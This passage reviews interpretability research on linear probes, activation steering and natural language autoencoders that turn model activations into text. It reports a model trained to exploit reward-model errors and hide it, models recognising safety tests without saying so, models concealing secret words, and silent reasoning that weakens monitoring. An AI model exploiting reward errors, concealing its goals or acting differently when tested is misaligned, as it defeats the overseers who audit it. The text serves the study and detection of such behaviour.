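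Averaging may help because each probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise specific to its own conflict, and those parts tend to offset one another. The study doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't steer with the plain mean difference, so it doesn't show whether the average of probes was the better choice. It does show that steering with weights from decoding probes can change a model's behaviour substantially.

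### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Most of these tests push a model towards a concept and check whether more of it appears in the output. Fel and colleagues say that a model *expresses* a concept to the extent that the concept appears in its activations or output, and *relies* on a concept if it uses that concept. A model can rely on a concept that never appears in its output. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request relies on recognising the harm, but its output contains nothing harmful.

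To train models not to rely on a chosen concept, Fel and colleagues had to choose between filters and patterns. They compared directions v of length 1 that maximise

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

where R²(v) is the squared correlation between v·X and the concept label, and V(v) is the variance of the activations along v. With γ = 0, only the correlation counts, and the result is the least-squares probe. With a very large γ, only the variance counts, and the direction may have little to do with the concept.

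The mean difference is the case γ = 1. If half the inputs have the concept and the label is +1 or −1, the covariance between v·X and the label is half of v·Δμ. Therefore

R²(v) = (v·Δμ)² / (4V(v))

and multiplying by V(v) leaves (v·Δμ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δμ. So a probe looks only for a direction that predicts the concept, while the mean difference gives equal weight to how much the activations vary along that direction.

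Fel and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird was on land, so a classifier could predict the training labels from the background alone. They kept the image network DINOv2 fixed, trained a classifier on its activations, and penalised the classifier for relying on the background along the chosen direction.

Worst-group accuracy was only about 61% to 63% with γ = 0, compared with above 94% with the mean difference. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between about 1 and 2, and then fell. It was probably low at γ = 0 because the penalty applied to a direction along which the activations barely vary, which left the classifier free to use the background along other directions. The mean difference wasn't always the best choice, since a γ of about 1.5 gave one of the classifiers another 1.5 percentage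 points.

### When the mean difference misses the concept

The mean difference can be much worse than a probe at reading a concept. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied an image network trained to recognise individual gorillas. A fitted linear probe identified the sex of gorillas it had never seen with an AUROC of up to 0.91, while the mean difference reached only 0.77. They conclude that the network encodes sex linearly, but not simply as the difference between the class averages.

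The small number of animals may have contributed. The training set had 15 males and 31 females of known sex, so the difference between their means also includes any other ways the two groups happened to differ.

The result fits with Sadeghi and Becker's, where the mean difference also read the concept less well. It doesn't contradict their steering results, because Nolting and colleagues steered only with the probe's direction and so didn't test whether it steers better than the mean difference. For each photograph, they found the five most similar photographs of other gorillas and took the most common identity among them. Pushing activations towards the opposite sex changed this identity from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of photographs, compared with under 4% for random directions. Less than 1% of the steered photographs ended up outside the network's normal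 range, so the effect probably doesn't come from general damage.

A probe could read whether a gorilla was an adult almost as well (AUROC 0.89), but steering along the probe's direction had a substantial effect only once it had pushed many activations outside their normal range. Two concepts that are about equally easy to read can therefore differ a lot in how easily steering along a probe's direction changes them.

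### What successful steering proves

If a push along a direction changes the output in the intended way, and random pushes with the same side effect produce much less of that change, then the later layers respond to something along that direction. But this doesn't show that the network uses the concept on ordinary inputs.

A direction that reads a concept can change the output even if the output never depends on the concept for ordinary inputs. One reason is that adding the direction may activate a part of the network that those inputs leave inactive. Suppose an activation has two units. The first equals the concept, x₁ = s, and no later layer uses it. The second, x₂, is zero for every ordinary input, and the output depends only on x₂. A decoding probe with weights [1, 1] computes x₁ + x₂ = s, so it reads the concept perfectly on ordinary inputs. Adding [1, 1] to the activation raises x₂,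 which changes the output.

The mean difference avoids this error. Here it points along [1, 0], because x₂ has the same average with and without the concept, so adding the mean difference leaves the output unchanged. This is a reason to trust steering with a mean difference more than steering with a probe. But correlated concepts are still a problem. If the mean difference for sentiment includes some of the direction for length, steering towards positive sentiment could change an output that depends only on length.

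The size of the push also matters. A later unit might respond only when x₂ is above 10, even though x₂ never exceeds 1 on real text. A large enough push would switch that unit on, but we would learn nothing about normal behaviour from the result. A limit on side effects reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sadeghi and Becker set their limit using neutral sentences, and they point out that two pushes with the same effect on those sentences may disrupt the task by different amounts. A more direct check is to compare the size of the push with how far the activation normally moves when the concept changes.

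Sadeghi and Becker's last experiment illustrates how hard it can be to identify what steering has changed, even when it works. They asked the models factual questions and steered them towards "unknown", using the mean difference in activations between questions with no correct answer in six attempts and questions with at least one. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

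This direction, like the one for Gemma's confidence, may mainly represent an inclination to abstain rather than what the model doesn't know, because the model had already abstained on most of the questions with no correct answer. Random pushes with the same side effect also raised abstention on the inconsistent errors, by 1 to 9 points, which suggests that the model was already close to abstaining on some of them.

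Unsuccessful steering is also hard to interpret. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read whether a model was going to answer correctly, but none of the seven kinds of direction tested, including a probe's weights and the mean difference, consistently changed the success rate on new questions. The model may not use the information the probes read, or adding a single fixed vector may be the wrong way to change it. The tests were also small.

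Evidence that a network uses a concept on ordinary inputs has to come from changes in activations that such inputs produce. Swapping activations between two inputs that differ only in the concept is closer to this than adding a vector, because both activations come from real runs. If the swap changes the output about as much as changing the input does, the network is probably using the concept at that point.

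## Predicting activations from written explanations

An encoding probe can explain an activation only with concepts a researcher has listed, whereas a written explanation can use almost any concept. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write explanations of a network's activations, then tested each explanation by having a model predict the activations from it.

### Simulating a single neuron

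In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to the neurons (individual units) of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's value on each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about food". Given only that explanation and some text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's value on every token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

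Suppose the text is "We ate warm bread near Paris". The neuron's values for the six words are 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the guesses are 0, 5, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. Its square, 0.94, is the share of the neuron's variance that the guesses would explain after rescaling. Simulation scoring is therefore an encoding probe for one unit, with a sentence as the concept and a language model in place of the regression.

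Predicting activations from written explanations also has trouble with correlated concepts, as encoding probes do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat the OpenAI researchers' own warning that the score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely correlates with it. Suppose a neuron responds to dates and its explanation is "names of months". The explanation would score well on news articles, where months mostly appear in dates, and badly on poems about April.

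### Rebuilding a whole activation from text

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) compresses each activation into a new English explanation, then tries to rebuild the whole vector from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

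The process has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the target model on some text and stores the activation X at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale X to length 1, which discards its size and keeps its direction.
2. A copy of the target model, the *verbaliser*, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. X takes the place of one token's embedding, the vector that normally stands for a word. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, Z.
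3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced X. It reads Z but never sees X or the original text. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into a prediction, X̂.
4. The researcher compares X̂ with X.

Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖X − X̂‖²

The reported score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained variance.

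The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbaliser's texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't be backpropagated through sampled, discrete words. It writes several explanations of the same activation, each of which receives the negative squared reconstruction error, −‖X − X̂‖², as its reward, and training makes higher-reward explanations more likely.

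This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of the text that a language model would be thinking about there. They then train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it learned in the warm start.

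The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For an NLA trained on the open model Gemma 3 27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

These scores would be very good for an encoding probe, but they mean something different here. For an encoding probe, a researcher labels the concept without consulting the network, so a good fit shows that the activation varies with a property of the input. The verbaliser writes its text from the activation, so a good fit shows that the text carries enough information to recover most of the vector, even if every sentence in it is false. The score is also a share of variance, so the unexplained 20% to 40% could include whatever matters most to the output.

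### What NLAs have found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations referred to the eventual language well before the reply, and almost never to other foreign languages. This led them to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the NLA.

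Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs in an auditing game. The game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from documents describing a fictitious study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting reward models. The paper reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

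That is a large relative improvement, but the auditors still failed in most attempts. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced explanations that mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so the auditors needed an NLA for an earlier layer.

The most consequential use has been to check whether models recognise safety tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to an evaluation. In a test of destructive coding, 16% of Opus 4.6's transcripts were counted as aware, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

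The model's belief can't be observed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The percentages are only useful for comparisons, because sampling more tokens would raise all of them. In a blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed openly.

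### Decoding into language without a reconstruction test

Other methods translate activations into language but do not reconstruct the activations from it. *LatentQA* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers record activations while the target model follows an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. A model given the instruction writes the correct answers, and the answering model learns to produce them from the activations alone.

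The *activation oracles* that Anthropic describes also learned from yes-or-no classification tasks and from predicting the text before or after an activation. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the researchers asked the oracle for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, even though they had trained only on activations from the model before it learned any secrets.

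*Predictive concept decoders* (Huang et al., 2025) pass the activation through a learned bottleneck in which only a few concepts can be active, so each answer has to draw on those concepts.

All three methods resemble decoding probes that output sentences. Researchers can measure their accuracy on questions with known answers, but the methods provide no way to check a new answer. A correct answer also doesn't show that the target model had worked it out. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself. Researchers have long had a similar worry about probes, which may learn the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the activations. The worry is greater here because a full language model can learn far more than a linear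 probe.

### The case for testing by reconstruction

The reconstruction test needs no labels, so researchers can apply it to any activation, including ones from situations where nobody knows the right answer. It also needs no question, so an NLA that keeps mentioning Russian does so without a hint, whereas an oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess from the question. In principle, the test also favors complete explanations, because leaving out something that affects the activation makes the reconstruction worse.

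There is some evidence that the text's ordinary meaning carries the information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. During training, explanations also became more useful for answering questions about the input and the model's behaviour. Some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

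Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether arithmetic on activations changes the verbaliser's text in the expected way. They took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", added the activations for "king" and "woman", and subtracted the one for "man". With activations from the words' own positions, the fourth word appeared in the text in 80% to 87% of samples across four models, and the subtracted word almost never did. A verbaliser that only produced vague associations would be unlikely to do this.

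Researchers can also turn an edited explanation into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the line break, the explanations suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

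Δ = X̂(edited text) − X̂(original text)

X′ = X + α ‖X‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

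In another example, Opus 4.6 had instructions to give an odd number but could see that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often than random pushes did. This is better evidence than the rhyme example, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original setup through Anthropic's public interface.

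### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test checks whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts: that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second won't change the score, and neither will replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does change the reconstruction, it improves the score whenever it moves X̂ closer to X, whether or not it is true. An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts, because they predict different effects on the output.

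The argument is sound because the reconstruction error depends only on X and X̂, so it would be the same if the later layers made no use of the activation. Both kinds of probe have this limitation, but it is easier to overlook with an NLA because its output often reads like an account of the model's reasons.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This does not settle the objection, because all the deleted claims were about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, and truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer.

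They apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. It could be a belief about being tested or a representation of how artificial the prompt looks, which would respond to the same changes.

Their proposed fix builds on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits a claim about what the activation does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They would also report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and label claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass such a test. This would help, although successful steering doesn't prove that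 a model uses the concept on ordinary inputs.

### Audits of individual claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim in an explanation. Dingeto took 1,517 claims from explanations of web text written by a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and ran the reconstructor again. On a scale where 0 is the match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match, the unedited explanations scored 0.84. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

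The 2.1% figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 as a rough correction still gives less than 8%. The scores held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so they seem to depend on general meaning. Linear probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than general meaning, so many details in the explanations were probably never in the activation.

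Dingeto found a different problem in small synthetic models, where the true content of every activation was known. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed *private codes*, meaning false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. For example, if the verbaliser always writes "Ben" when the thief in a story is Anna, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to read "Ben" as Anna. The reconstruction is then accurate even though the text is wrong.

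Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To detect them, Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's texts. In the parts of the text that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing tests could miss a code like this, because a paraphrase or translation would keep the word "Ben". Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes, but swapping the reconstructor is a sensible check.

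Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the target model's training. Linear classifiers attached to a chosen layer predict selected content, and their errors count towards the model's loss, which keeps that content easy to decode. In the synthetic models, new verbalisers then described the selected content almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, verbalisers stated the selected content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never in the control.

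The greater benefit in Pythia was that a separate linear probe could check the verbaliser's claims. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. But this check works only for content chosen before training, which removes much of the reason for using an unsupervised explanation.

### Tampering with the warm start

Researchers have also tested how much an NLA's explanations depend on the summaries Claude writes for the warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and altered only those summaries. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of that stage of training. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps,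 only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned it.

These results are reassuring. Explanations have a length limit, so words that don't help reconstruct the activation take space from words that could. A bias from the warm start will therefore probably fade if it is unrelated to the activation.

The third version was more damaging. Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false, and a language model then checked the claims in the resulting explanations against the text.

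| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before (%) | True claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, even though one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. This is experimental evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument, at least for claims about the input. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful.

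The final passage of each explanation may account for much of the score. It usually quotes the last token, and Claude tended to quote that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA warm-started on only the final passages reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims could also help predict activations if they vary consistently with the text, as in a private code.

The Qwen NLA used a small model and a fifth of the training documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model, and larger NLAs are more truthful. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people, places or things and 24% of claims about other details. But its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than the Qwen NLA's, so the score is also a poor guide to which NLA is more truthful.

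### Why training can increase invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference could come from the models or from how each team judged the claims. Both results are evidence against the idea that optimising reconstruction will gradually remove false claims.

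The explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the source text from the explanation alone, and the model's answers increasingly depended on details of the particular text. An explanation can therefore be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported. In explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source, yet the explanations allowed 79% to 86% accuracy on classification questions.

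They suggest that the problem arises partly because the reconstructor has to make a single prediction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without an explanation, the reconstructor might guess "right". The squared error is then 0, 4, 2 or 2, with an average of 2. If the explanation correctly describes the direction as horizontal, the same guess has an error of 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. Guessing another direction does no better, so the verbaliser isn't rewarded for ruling out half the possibilities.

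In their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor receives both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", an explanation that describes the direction as horizontal now helps. The verbaliser's reward combines the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA (%) | Flow-NLA (%) | Classification accuracy, standard NLA (%) | Flow-NLA (%) |
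|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevents the increase during training without making the explanations less informative. But most claims remain unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true.

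### The target model's knowledge or the verbaliser's

A verbaliser could also be accurate without revealing anything about the target model's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested a verbaliser trained on LatentQA and Patchscopes, an untrained method that inserts activations into an ordinary prompt, on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbaliser answered 64% correctly. The same model also got 64% when given the original text and the question, without any activations. In the currency example, the activations only needed to convey which country the text mentioned, because the verbaliser could supply the currency itself.

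One experiment separated the target model's knowledge from the verbalisers' by training the target on biographies of made-up people with attributes such as invented foods. The verbalisers, which had not seen the biographies, got every question about these people wrong. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser's model had learned about the people, so accuracy should have been close to zero if the answers came from the target's activations. It was 12% to 45% for the trained verbaliser and 24% to 50% for Patchscopes. The verbalisers recognised the names and supplied facts that the target model didn't have.

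The failure on unknown facts is less conclusive. In an easier version of the test, a linear probe on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% right, so the facts may have been hard to find there by any method. Li and colleagues also didn't test NLAs, whose texts have to help rebuild the activation. But the reconstruction test may not solve the problem, because the reconstructor is a copy of the same model and probably makes the same associations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the NLA in the auditing game from the misaligned model, so the verbaliser started with that model's knowledge of the fictitious study. That doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

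Better evidence comes from models trained to keep a word secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs made for four original models, along with 20 altered versions of each model, all trained to conceal different words. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's on the same prompt, then gave the difference to the verbaliser. Its text revealed the hidden word for most of the altered models. The word couldn't have come from the input, because the most informative tokens came before the user's message, and the verbaliser couldn't have known in advance which word a given model was hiding. Verbalisers can therefore report information specific to the target's activations, though not reliably.

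### How far researchers trust the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and checking any important conclusion by another method. They give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these claims are more often true. They also warn that the verbaliser can infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

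Šekrst and Geld point out that an NLA's explanations are hardest to check where they are most useful. Researchers can compare a claim about the input with the input itself, but in a real audit they have no record of the model's hidden beliefs to check a claim against. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

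When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May, it nevertheless planned to keep using them to audit models before release. Its researchers are also increasingly concerned that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update describes a shift from trying to explain every mechanism in a network to safety work with benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring methods that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as models do more of their reasoning silently.
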